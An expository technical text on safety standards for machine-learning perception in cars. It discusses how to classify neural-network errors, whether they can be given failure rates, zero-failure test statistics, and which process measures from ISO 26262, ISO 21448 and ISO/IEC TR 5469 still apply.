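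### A stop sign that the network may miss

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a network that detects traffic signs. He assumes that others handle random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform, meaning the computer and software that run the network. Developers have to follow ISO 26262 for those. He can then discuss data, training and tests as if the platform always computed correctly.

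This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the parts are not independent, since retraining the network can change how many bit flips are dangerous. Hawkins's own design also requires the network's developers to consider some hardware damage. Another component may reject a picture because of dead pixels or other detectable camera damage before the network receives it, so the developers have to decide how much damage the network can tolerate.

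Hawkins derives the network's requirements from the needs of the vehicle. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and from that how likely the car may be to miss any single sign. They then consider how many pictures the car takes of each sign and how much distance it needs to stop. The resulting requirement is that the network must detect stop signs, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands on the car's path within 80 metres. (Hawkins bases the acceptable number of missed signs on an analysis in line with ISO 26262, so in his example the standard for malfunctions sets the limit for insufficiencies too.)

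At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 170 frames in that time, of which the network may get about nine wrong. If the nine are scattered, the software that tracks signs has plenty of other frames to use. Each wrong prediction is an error, but none breaks the requirement.

However, the wording does not specify how the misses may be distributed, so the percentage alone cannot distinguish harmless scattered errors from a gap that needs repair. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a network that always detects nineteen of twenty signs and never detects the twentieth would also comply, provided each sign appears in equally many frames. A car that relied on this network would drive straight past the twentieth sign.

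### A class for uncertainty

VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering, took a different approach in its application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61. The abstract of Part 1 (VDE, 2021) describes a development life cycle modelled on functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. Later parts give more detail, and one of them, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (VDE, 2025), covers development at the level of individual technologies.

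The ideas behind the rule appear in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss. In it, Putzer and Wozniak treat AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, partly because a network's requirements are implicit in its training data. By contrast, Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, report that medical regulation generally treats a learned model as software, largely generated from data by other software. On that view, a wrong prediction is a software problem, and the existing category of systematic failures covers it.

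Some accounts of the German rule report that it adds a third class, uncertainty-related failures, to the random and systematic ones. Putzer and Wozniak's white paper, which does not use that term, proposes that developers deliver each AI element with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value for how trustworthy their methods and measurements have made the element. This sounds closer to systematic capability, the IEC 61508 grade for careful development, than to a failure rate. Putzer and Wozniak leave the definition to later papers.

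Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that in 2019 Putzer also promoted λ_AI, a measure similar to the hazard rates of functional safety, and they complain that he gave no concise definition. A definition matters because a network's errors have no natural unit. Suppose a network misses the pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000. On a country road with one encounter an hour, that is 0.001 misses an hour, or a million FIT. In a city with 20 encounters an hour, it is 20 million FIT. Without a definition, λ_AI could mean either of these rates, or the share of pictures that the network gets wrong.

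Uncertainty is also a poor basis for a separate class because it would group the dark coat, which calls for a better sensor, with the umbrella gap, which calls for more data.

The words "random" and "systematic" cause further confusion because they have another meaning in measurement theory, where random errors are the scatter between repeated measurements and systematic errors are a constant bias. Delseny and colleagues start from this meaning when they write that ISO 26262 covers only systematic errors in software, whereas machine learning models also have random ones. A network that estimates a pedestrian's distance with a scatter of 30 centimetres has a random error in this sense, even though its chip has no fault and the same picture always produces the same estimate.

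### Systematic fault, separate class or neither

An insufficiency can be seen as a kind of systematic fault because both are present from the start, have an effect only when triggered, and disappear only when somebody changes the design. ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for keeping software failures in the systematic category because measuring them as if they were random breakdowns does not help engineers find the design problems that cause them.

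ISO nevertheless treats insufficiencies separately from faults because they need different countermeasures. An engineer who follows ISO 26262 looks for ways the car could depart from its intended function. This analysis cannot reveal that the intended function was itself unsafe, or that the technology was never good enough to perform it.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show that an analysis of faults alone can miss hazards. In their example, a driving aid lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road close to a motorway, the system misidentifies the road as the motorway and offers the feature. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and collide with something.

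ISO 26262 rates such an event by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the possible injuries as severe, the situation as rare and the event as normally controllable. This combination gets no automotive safety integrity level, so the ordinary quality process is enough. Under ISO 21448, their same ratings for severity and controllability were enough to require a further assessment of the remaining risk.

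The example is a good reason to carry out both analyses, but weaker evidence that there are two kinds of fault. The event and the injuries are the same in both. The results differ because ISO 26262 considers how rare the situation is at this stage, while the first check under ISO 21448 does not. A committee could change either rule without deciding what counts as a fault.

That suggests the class of a problem matters less than the remedy, since the class makes no difference to an injured pedestrian. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work on BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself under limited conditions and requires the driver to take over when asked. The framework reduces the risks from hardware and software faults, performance limits and insufficient specifications to one acceptable level. The aim is a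 "positive risk balance", in which the system's safety benefits outweigh the risks it adds.

Werling and colleagues still have to identify the different causes to reduce them. A carmaker can use a common target to judge when the car is safe enough, but the engineers need to know the causes to decide whether to buy more pictures, fit another sensor or replace a chip.

### Four missed pedestrians

Four hypothetical misses put these views to the test. In each, the chip is healthy and runs the released weights.

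| Why the car missed the pedestrian | Systematic fault? | Closest ISO class | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators left people with prams unmarked in the training pictures | Yes | Unclear: systematic error or insufficiency | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Nobody thought of wheelchair users | Yes, in the specification | Insufficiency of specification | Extend the specification and the data, then retrain |
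| Low sun hid the pedestrian | Yes, if engineers may change the whole car | Performance insufficiency | Another kind of sensor, or a lower speed |
| The network misses one ordinary encounter in 1,000, as agreed | Doubtful | Performance insufficiency with an accepted risk | Tracking over several pictures, a second sensor |

The **prams** are the clearest case of a fault. The annotators were told to mark every person and did not, so anyone who compares the labels with the instructions can see the mistake. The network then learned accurately from wrong examples. ISO's classes are least helpful here. If UL Solutions' chain is a guide, a flaw in the training data leads to an insufficiency. But if a bug in the annotation software deleted the labels, "systematic error" fits at least as well. Either way, the developers have to correct the labels and retrain, but they also need to know whether to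 instruct the annotators better or repair the software.

The network that misses the wheelchair user meets every requirement in its specification, because the specification's list of road users leaves out wheelchair users. It may also pass every test, since the testers worked from the same list. IEC 61508 has always counted specification mistakes among the causes of systematic failures, so this is a systematic fault, but an engineer who only checks the network against its specification will not find it. ISO 21448 helps because it requires someone to ask which road users the specification leaves out.

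Like the dark coat, the glare causes a failure that is systematic for the car but that new weights cannot fix. Calling it a network fault would lead developers to collect pictures that cannot solve the problem. "Performance insufficiency" describes it better, because the camera meets its data sheet specifications but still does not perform well enough.

The **expected error** is the hardest to call a fault. The light was good, the pedestrian was an adult walking normally, and the network detects nearly everyone in similar pictures. Retraining could eliminate this miss, as the IEC 61508 definition requires, and still leave the miss rate at one in a thousand. Braband and Schäbe would count these errors toward the allowed rate of dangerous random failures, even though no hardware has degraded. Under ISO 21448, the limitation may remain if its risk is not unreasonable. The carmaker judges this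 by an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, which it can derive from traffic statistics.

The table's remedies column separates the four cases best. The systematic label covers at least three of them, though their repairs differ, and ISO's classes group the glare with the expected error. An engineer who has to prevent the next accident should therefore start from the remedy. The classes matter more earlier, when a company decides which analyses to carry out and who is responsible for them.

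People may also be tempted to call a miss an "expected error" to avoid investigating it. Suppose a carmaker expected its fleet to miss twelve pedestrians in a year, and it missed ten. The total is no cause for concern. But suppose five of the ten had umbrellas, although only 2% of encounters involve one. If misses were spread evenly over all encounters, a cluster like this would occur in fewer than one in a million such years. The fleet therefore has a problem with umbrellas, which the carmaker will find only by checking what the missed pedestrians had in common.

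## Whether network errors can be given a failure rate

A carmaker that expects its fleet to fail to detect twelve pedestrians a year has in effect given its neural network a failure rate. Researchers disagree about whether that rate belongs in the same budget as the chips' failure rates. They disagree about what kind of failure a wrong answer is and whether anyone can measure the rate well enough to use it.

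### Spending part of the hardware budget

Braband and Schäbe, from Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, make the most direct case for including it. They compare training a network to fitting a straight line to data. An engineer estimates the line's slope from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different slope. They regard training as the same operation with a more flexible curve and far more data. The weights are therefore estimates with some spread, and they conclude that the network's decisions will be random too.

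They add that functional safety requires a predictable system, whereas a learned model is predictable only statistically. Its software therefore adds to the dangerous random failures, and the designer has to reserve part of the allowed failure probability for the software. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. They allot half of this probability, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the algorithm.

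The weak step in the argument is the one from random weights to random decisions, because a finished network is a fixed function. The network still has a failure probability without this step, because the pictures it receives arrive at random. But the source of the randomness matters when a spare chip running the same network is added. If hardware and the network each contribute 0.05 to a total failure probability of 0.1, the spare reduces only the hardware's share, and the probability that both channels fail together is about 0.05² + 0.05 = 0.0525. Treating the whole 0.1 as random hardware failure would give 0.1² = 0.01, less than a fifth of that. An analyst can therefore include a network's failure probability in the sum, but only as a common cause that identical spares do not reduce.

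The software part of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe interpret this entry as covering only AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable. On that reading, it would not rule out a network that performs the control function itself.

They write that a developer has to show that the model is of the right type, that the training data are representative and that the measure of error used in training is justified. Otherwise, the model may have systematic flaws, which their budget does not cover. They see only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment. The developer can use AI where its mistakes harm nobody, or add a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision.

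Clause 10.2.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, adopts much of this but not the budget for random failures. It notes that engineers usually describe a trained system's performance statistically when the input has many continuous dimensions. Developers cannot obtain a hard upper limit on the error rate, but they can calculate a confidence interval for it if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. The clause then lists two steps of a typical assessment, analysing the model and treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. Braband and Schäbe list both steps in almost the same words, but between them they include a third, taking part of the budget for random failures. The technical report omits that step, so it accepts statistical evidence but does not specify where the evidence belongs in the safety calculation.

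### Objections from two sides

Delseny and colleagues also believe that learned models have random errors, but they conclude that today's software standards do not fit such models and that new ones are needed. An acceptable error rate would then be part of the network's specification, as it is for a hardware component. The size of this rate would determine what the developers have to do:

- If the network errs far more often than the system's acceptable risk allows, better engineering of the network is beside the point, and an independent component has to filter out the errors.
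- If the two are of similar size, the developers have to control both the network's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes.
- If the network errs far less often, engineering mistakes dominate, and the existing standards are enough.

This scheme is useful, but it assumes a trustworthy rate. Delseny and colleagues concede that an error rate measured on a data set cannot serve as a safety indicator as it stands, and that they know of no practical way to extend it to driving on real roads.

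In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf classifies the failures of learned models as systematic and objects to borrowing methods from hardware safety. Hardware engineers often use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they examine how each component could break and what would follow. The method suits parts with known failure rates, but in her view it will not uncover the design problems behind a network's failures.

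An average miss rate does not reveal the umbrella gap, which supports her objection. But her own account of risk also needs likelihoods. In an illustrative example, she rates the hazard of biased text from a language model as "occasional", which means a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. Somebody has to estimate that likelihood, so her objection applies to hardware methods and component rates rather than to every use of probability.

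Kläs and colleagues agree with her that the faults are systematic but still want to quantify them. The targets in IEC 61508 apply to a whole safety function, and a systematic fault that becomes active adds to that function's failures like any other fault. Kläs and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that the network's remaining faults will become active during use, and point out that sophisticated techniques for this exist.

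They do not let the number replace careful development. A second argument must show that the developers avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. Otherwise, a developer with a lenient target could stop as soon as the network met it, even if the network could easily be improved further.

This position is the most convincing of the four. A fault can have a systematic mechanism and still have a probability of being triggered, as any failure region does under a given operational profile. The position also partly answers Khlaaf, because the search for causes continues alongside the measurement. However, some inputs to the calculation, such as how often a car will leave its intended area of use, rest partly on expert judgement.

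### An assurance level for aircraft software

Aviation sets some of the strictest failure targets of any industry but gives software no failure probability. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), engineers follow the guideline ARP 4754 to analyse each function of the aircraft and decide how often it may fail. For flight control, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The software for that function has to comply with DO-178, a standard that prescribes fully traceable development. Delseny and colleagues explain that the risk determines an assurance level, which sets how strict the development rules are. As with systematic capability in IEC 61508, nobody converts the level into failures per hour.

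Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. The software was doing what its designers had specified, and checking a program against its requirements offers little protection when the requirements are wrong.

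The approach is harder to apply to a network because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A certifying authority therefore has less reason to trust the process alone, and more reason to ask for a measurement, than it has with a conventional program.

### A classifier with one input

Braband and Schäbe show what such a measurement involves with about the simplest classifier that can learn from data. It sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to a single number x. In each class, x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m_L or m_R and standard deviation σ_L or σ_R. The classifier answers "left" if x is no greater than a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. Writing Φ(u) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most u, the error probabilities are:

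- for a left object: α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)
- for a right object: β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R)

Suppose that the standard deviations are equal, the means are ten standard deviations apart and the threshold is midway between them. Each mean is then five standard deviations from the threshold, so both error probabilities are 1 − Φ(5), or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Separation this wide would be rare in practice. Even so, at one decision a second, the classifier makes 3,600 decisions and about 10⁻³ errors an hour. If every error is dangerous, this rate is a hundred thousand times the SIL 4 upper limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

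The developers also have to estimate the means and standard deviations from examples. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with the least favourable value in its confidence interval. They then add 2γ to the error probability, where γ is the chance that a true value lies outside its interval. In their SIL 1 example, the algorithm's share of 0.05 consists of α = 0.025 and 2γ = 0.025.

With 100 examples of each class and the same γ, the true standard deviation could be about 19% larger than the estimate, and each mean about 0.23 standard deviations closer to the threshold. The calculated error probability then rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Adding 2γ brings the total to just over 0.025, nearly all of it an allowance for the small sample. This total fits the SIL 1 budget but is far too high for SIL 2, which allows the whole function to fail on at most one demand in a hundred.

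The assumption that values follow a normal distribution is a bigger problem. Knowing only the mean and standard deviation of a class guarantees that at most 1/(1 + 5²), or 3.8%, of its values lie five or more standard deviations above the mean. Assuming a normal distribution lowers this figure by a factor of more than 100,000, but no practical sample is large enough to confirm the assumption that far from the mean. If one object in 100,000 is atypical and falls on the wrong side of the threshold, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no such object, yet the true error probability will be more than 30 times the calculated one. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known.

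### Why video frames are poor evidence

The figure of 10⁻³ errors an hour equals the rate of separate failures only if the errors are independent. If they come in runs of 30, the classifier averages the same number of errors but has only about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ runs an hour, which is still more than 3,000 times the SIL 4 limit.

Errors in video tend to come in runs, because a thirtieth of a second after a miss, the camera records the same person in the same coat and light, against almost the same background. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of pictures, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in five given pictures would be 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If the network keeps missing anyone it misses once, the probability is 1%. The share of wrong pictures is not enough to determine where between these two figures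 the probability for a real car lies.

The same dependence makes a large collection of test pictures less informative than its size suggests. If n pictures come in groups of m, and errors within a group have correlation ρ, the collection is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pictures. A car approaching a stop sign may take about 170 pictures of it. With a correlation of 0.5, those are equivalent to about two independent pictures, and 100,000 pictures from such approaches are equivalent to about 1,200. Treating each encounter as one trial is safer.

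### How many trials without a failure

Suppose that the developers test the network on n independent encounters that represent real use, and it detects every pedestrian. A network with failure probability p per encounter would pass such a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developers rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

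The last step holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 encounters, the developers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If they allow for one miss, they need about 4,700. The same formula works for hours of operation when the failure rate is constant.

| Level | Failure-free demands for the upper limit | Failure-free hours for the upper limit |
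|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 3 × 10⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ |

Whether a network's failure rate can be measured depends on which column applies. A carmaker could collect 30,000 encounters with some effort. But at SIL 4 in continuous use, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have to run for 75 years without a failure. A million cars would have to do so for nine months, with the public on the road throughout the test.

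Emergency braking needs evidence about both its probability of failure on demand and its failure rate per hour. Missing a pedestrian is a failure on demand, while a needless emergency stop on a motorway can happen at any moment and is therefore measured per hour. A network may pass a convincing test for missed pedestrians before anyone has shown that its rate of dangerous false alarms is low enough.

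Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. With the hourly failure-rate bands on a reference poster from the instrument maker PR electronics, the bound gives 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ for SIL 4. Their SIL 1 figure therefore matches the strictest end of its band, while their SIL 4 figure matches the most lenient. Comparing the two figures makes SIL 4 look only 100 times harder to demonstrate than SIL 1, when the difference is a factor of 1,000. Their conclusion that such hours are hard to accumulate is right either way.

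IEC 61508 provides for evidence of this kind in Annex D of Part 7, which gives guidance on estimating failure probabilities from earlier operation of the same software (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*). Developers might use it to show that a program built to SIL 1 also satisfies SIL 2. By the bound, this would take about three million failure-free hours in continuous use.

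Delseny and colleagues get a far more discouraging number from a theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which limits how much worse a classifier can perform on new data than on its training data. Leaving out constants, the gap is at most about √(V/N), where N is the number of training examples and V measures how complex the model is. With V = 10⁵, reducing the gap to 10⁻⁵ takes about 10¹⁵ examples.

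A failure-free test would support a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ after only 300,000 trials. The theorem requires far more data because it covers every network that training could have produced, while the test covers only the one the developers chose before they looked at the test data.

Kaindl and Kramer propose using newer theoretical error bounds to calculate the car's hazard rate, and hope this will lead to better safety cases than conventional software has today. They acknowledge that these bounds still differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude, although both rank networks in a similar order. For now, such a bound may help developers choose between two networks, but fresh test data give a much better estimate of how often the chosen one fails.

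### What spoils the estimate

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative, that the answers are marked correctly and that the network stays the same. Any of these assumptions can fail without affecting the test result in a noticeable way.

Suppose a network misses 5% of pedestrians with umbrellas and 0.05% of all others. If 1% of encounters involve an umbrella, it misses about one pedestrian in 1,000. In a rainier region where the share is 10%, it misses about one in 180. A customer in the rainier region can calculate the local average if the developers report the two miss rates separately, but has to repeat the whole test if they publish only a single average.

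Kläs and colleagues include changed conditions in their calculation for a network that detects stop signs. They aim to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of missing a sign without a warning is below 0.002. To meet this target in a test on 100,000 pictures from German roads, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs. A rate of 0.002 would produce 200 misses on average, and the limit is lower to allow for chance.

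They then suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or the authorities have redesigned the sign. Nobody can draw a representative sample of such uses, so they assume that the network always fails on them. These failures take up a quarter of the target failure probability of 0.002, so the test has to demonstrate a failure probability of about 0.0015 within the scope.

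**Wrong labels** reduce the permitted number of observed misses even more. Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst case, that every wrong label hides a real miss. Without the allowance for uses outside the scope, one wrong label in 1,000 lowers the permitted number from 149 to under 64. Under this assumption, a larger test does not help once the target failure rate is as low as the share of wrong labels. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the developers would need labels with fewer than one mistake in a million, or a way to show that the mistakes do not hide failures.

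**Reused test data** make a network look better than it is. Take a network that misses 0.3% of pedestrians. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a miss. If the developers retrain it 20 times, try each version on the same 1,000 encounters and release the first that passes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%, even if no version is any better than the first. (This treats the versions' results as independent, which overstates the effect because retrained networks share many errors.)

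The danger is greater if the developers add the missed test pictures to the training data, since the network can then learn the test. Kaindl and Kramer's procedure is vulnerable to this because it has developers retrain with additional data, including difficult cases, until the error bound is good enough. They recognise that this may make the training data differ from the data in real use. Reserving fresh encounters for every attempt remedies the problem of repeated testing, but it makes each attempt expensive.

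A representative sample may contain very few rare but severe cases. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, a test with 3,000 encounters will contain about three. Detecting all three is weak evidence, because a network that misses 63% of wheelchair users would still detect all three one time in twenty. Clause 10.2.5 of the technical report recommends including severe events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. The developers might test 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users separately. They would then have to weight the results by how often such encounters occur in ordinary traffic before quoting a failure rate.

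Retraining a network invalidates the old result, because Annex D applies only to exactly the same software. A carmaker that updates its network every three months can therefore never accumulate a year of evidence for any version. It has to choose between removing a known weakness and keeping a record that applies to the network in its cars.

### What the assessor already believes

A zero-failure test does not account for how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian statistics can include this by starting from the assessor's degree of belief and updating it with the test result, but an assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution. A conservative version of the method requires only one modest statement from the assessor and makes the rest of the distribution as unfavourable as possible.

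Suppose that the assessor has studied the development record and is 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. The developers want to claim that it is below 10⁻³. In the least favourable case, the network either has a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ or one that just misses the claim. After n encounters without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9/0.1) × ((1 − 10⁻⁴)/(1 − 10⁻³))ⁿ ≈ 9 × e^(0.0009n)

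The odds reach 19 to 1, or a 95% probability, after about 830 encounters instead of 3,000. But if the developers claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ itself, no test, however long, can distinguish the good network from the bad one, because the two would have almost the same failure probability.

The conclusion depends on the 90% figure. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an assessor may have grounds to assign some probability to a small conventional program having no faults, in which case it will never fail. An assessor cannot do this for a pedestrian detector that has already missed people in test pictures, and would have to base the 90% on earlier networks that were developed by similar processes and have known failure rates on the road.

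### A certificate for emergency braking

Levy and Perl propose basing certification on statistical tests. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability δ and a range ε of disturbances, such as noise or glare, within which the network has to work. They compare δ to a speed limit, because both reflect how many accidents society will tolerate and engineers cannot derive either from the technology. The developer would then have to show that the network's failure probability is below δ.

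Two existing tools provide the measurement. RoMA makes many copies of a picture, each slightly disturbed within the range ε, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how likely a disturbance is to cause an error. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures of one class, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

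Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with the camera network of an emergency braking system. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. They report no measurements and describe the example as a proof of concept that still needs a trial on a real system.

Levy and Perl's own formula makes such a trial impractical. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). To reduce the margin to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the developer needs ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, a computer would take about 73,000 years to process them. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but even the zero-failure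 bound requires 4.6 billion trials at this confidence. The developer would also still have to convert the result from a probability per picture to a rate per hour.

The tools avoid waiting for actual errors by relying on the normal distribution, and this reliance has the same weakness here as in the classifier with one input. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which RoMA's estimates differed from exact values by less than 1%. In one test on a language model, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% where the true value was 94.61%. This is accurate enough for ordinary purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the 10⁻⁹ that the certificate is supposed to guarantee.

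A more basic problem is that the procedure samples only pictures that the network classifies correctly before anyone disturbs them. If the network misses everyone under an umbrella, those pictures never enter the sample, and the car can still be certified. The tools measure how easily a disturbance changes a correct answer, which is only part of the risk to a pedestrian.

The proposal's best idea works without these tools. An authority publishes δ before the test, so the developer cannot choose a target to suit the result, and anyone can repeat the test to challenge the certificate. For example, the authority could set a limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. An independent laboratory could then test each new version of the network on about 4,600 encounters that the developers had never seen, and refuse the certificate after a single miss.

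## Process measures against systematic errors

Testing a network on thousands of new encounters can keep a bad one off the road, but developers cannot use the test to decide which pictures to collect or how to label them. Safety standards for ordinary software prescribe the development steps that come before testing, and a developer who follows them can claim a systematic capability instead of a failure rate. Many of these steps have no counterpart in developing a trained network, so the standards bodies have had to work out which ones still apply and what should replace the others.

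### Rules written for programs

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) compared the 2011 edition of the car safety standard with how developers build learned components. The standard's software part follows the V-model, in which developers refine requirements into a design and then into code, then test each level against its specification. This assumes that every level has a complete specification. The assumption fails when developers use training images instead, because the images cannot include every situation.

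The gap comes from the task itself. Salay and colleagues argue that rules cannot completely define a pedestrian, and that people also need examples to learn such categories. They recommend conventional programming for any function that developers can fully specify, and partial specifications for the rest. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can remove some false detections, but it cannot recover pedestrians that the network misses.

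Code coverage is also of little use for testing neural networks. In ordinary software, it measures the share of statements or branches that the tests have executed. If a program has a separate branch for people under umbrellas and no test has entered it, testers can see that this case is untested. The software that runs the camera network has no such branch. It repeats the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single picture executes practically every statement, and coverage would be just as high with random weights. The general reason, according to clause 9.2.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), is that the structure of an ordinary program corresponds to some extent to the structure of the problem, whereas most learned models lack this correspondence.

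The 2011 edition listed 75 software techniques, of which 34 concern single components. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 do not apply to learned components at all. One example is the ban on using the same variable name for several purposes. Some techniques apply unchanged, such as testing at the limits of an input's range, and others need adapting, such as a walk-through in which colleagues read the code together. Most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged belong to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smaller.

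The 40% is a proportion of techniques, not a measure of lost safety. Losing the ability to trace a behaviour to a requirement matters far more than losing the rule about variable names. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard state the intent of each technique, so that developers could use any accepted method of making an implementation clearer. That would remove the bias towards conventional code, but an assessor would have to judge whether a method makes millions of weights clearer.

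They also advise against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Any division of tasks within such a network emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it. The emergency braking system avoids this problem because its brake controller is a separate program that engineers can specify and test in the usual way.

### Three classes and six usage levels

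Later standards address some of the problems raised in this analysis. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements for data sets. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance, rather than requirements, on the earlier decision of whether a developer can use the existing standards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no suitable methods are known. The technical report combines the class with a usage level, which depends on what the AI does.

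| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, automated decisions possible | Camera network that can trigger the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, no automated decisions | Network that diagnoses a dirty camera |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | Tool that writes part of the brake controller |
| B2 | Development tool, no automated decisions | Tool that suggests test scenes |
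| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | Route planner that avoids busy crossings |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Voice assistant on a separate computer |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class of AI technology because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At all other levels, Class II technology must meet additional requirements, and the technical report describes no way to use Class III technology. Levels A1 to C also exclude networks that keep learning after delivery.

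ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes a worked example of a car's camera network much like the one considered here. It rates the network A1 and Class II, on the grounds that suitable methods can still be found. This is close to circular, because a developer has to find those methods before knowing that the network belongs in Class II. The example names seven desirable properties, including robustness, diversity and the ability to generalise, but works through only one. It states the others as questions, such as what diversity means for deep learning. A developer who cannot answer these questions for a particular network has no good reason to call it Class II.

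To find the answers, developers are supposed to follow a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, the developers choose the properties they need, break each property into topics, select methods for each topic and set criteria for accepting the result. For the umbrella problem, the stage is inducing knowledge, the property is specifiability, and the topic is the content of the data set. The developers might select rainy pictures by hand or use active learning, in which they label the pictures that are hardest for the current network. An acceptance criterion could be a minimum number of umbrella encounters from each region where the car is sold.

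### Library code and learned weights

The parts of a network can belong to different classes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 places the lower levels, such as libraries written in C++, in Class I, while deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. The camera network could be divided as follows.

| Part | What engineers can check it against | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine that multiplies tables of numbers | The mathematical definition of the product, with a rounding tolerance | Code review, coding rules, unit tests |
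| Converter that prepares the network for the chip | The original network's outputs | Tool qualification, comparison of outputs |
| Layout of the layers | The design documents | Design review, limits on size |
| Weights | No correct value for any single weight | Data requirements, training records, independent tests |

The library's multiplication routine has a complete specification. If it returns 58 where the product is 50, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it without affecting other correct results. A correct routine also multiplies bad weights correctly, so evidence that the library is correct does not show that the network can detect pedestrians. Developers still need that evidence, because they can trust a test of the weights only if the car does the same arithmetic as the test computer.

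Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses 19 tables to interpret each software technique in IEC 61508-3 for AI. Coding standards apply to library code but are very difficult to apply to the models. Limits on module size can be set in nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. Formal proof is possible for parts of the system but hardly for all of it. Developers may train a network with a general-purpose framework such as TensorFlow and then convert it for the car with a certified tool.

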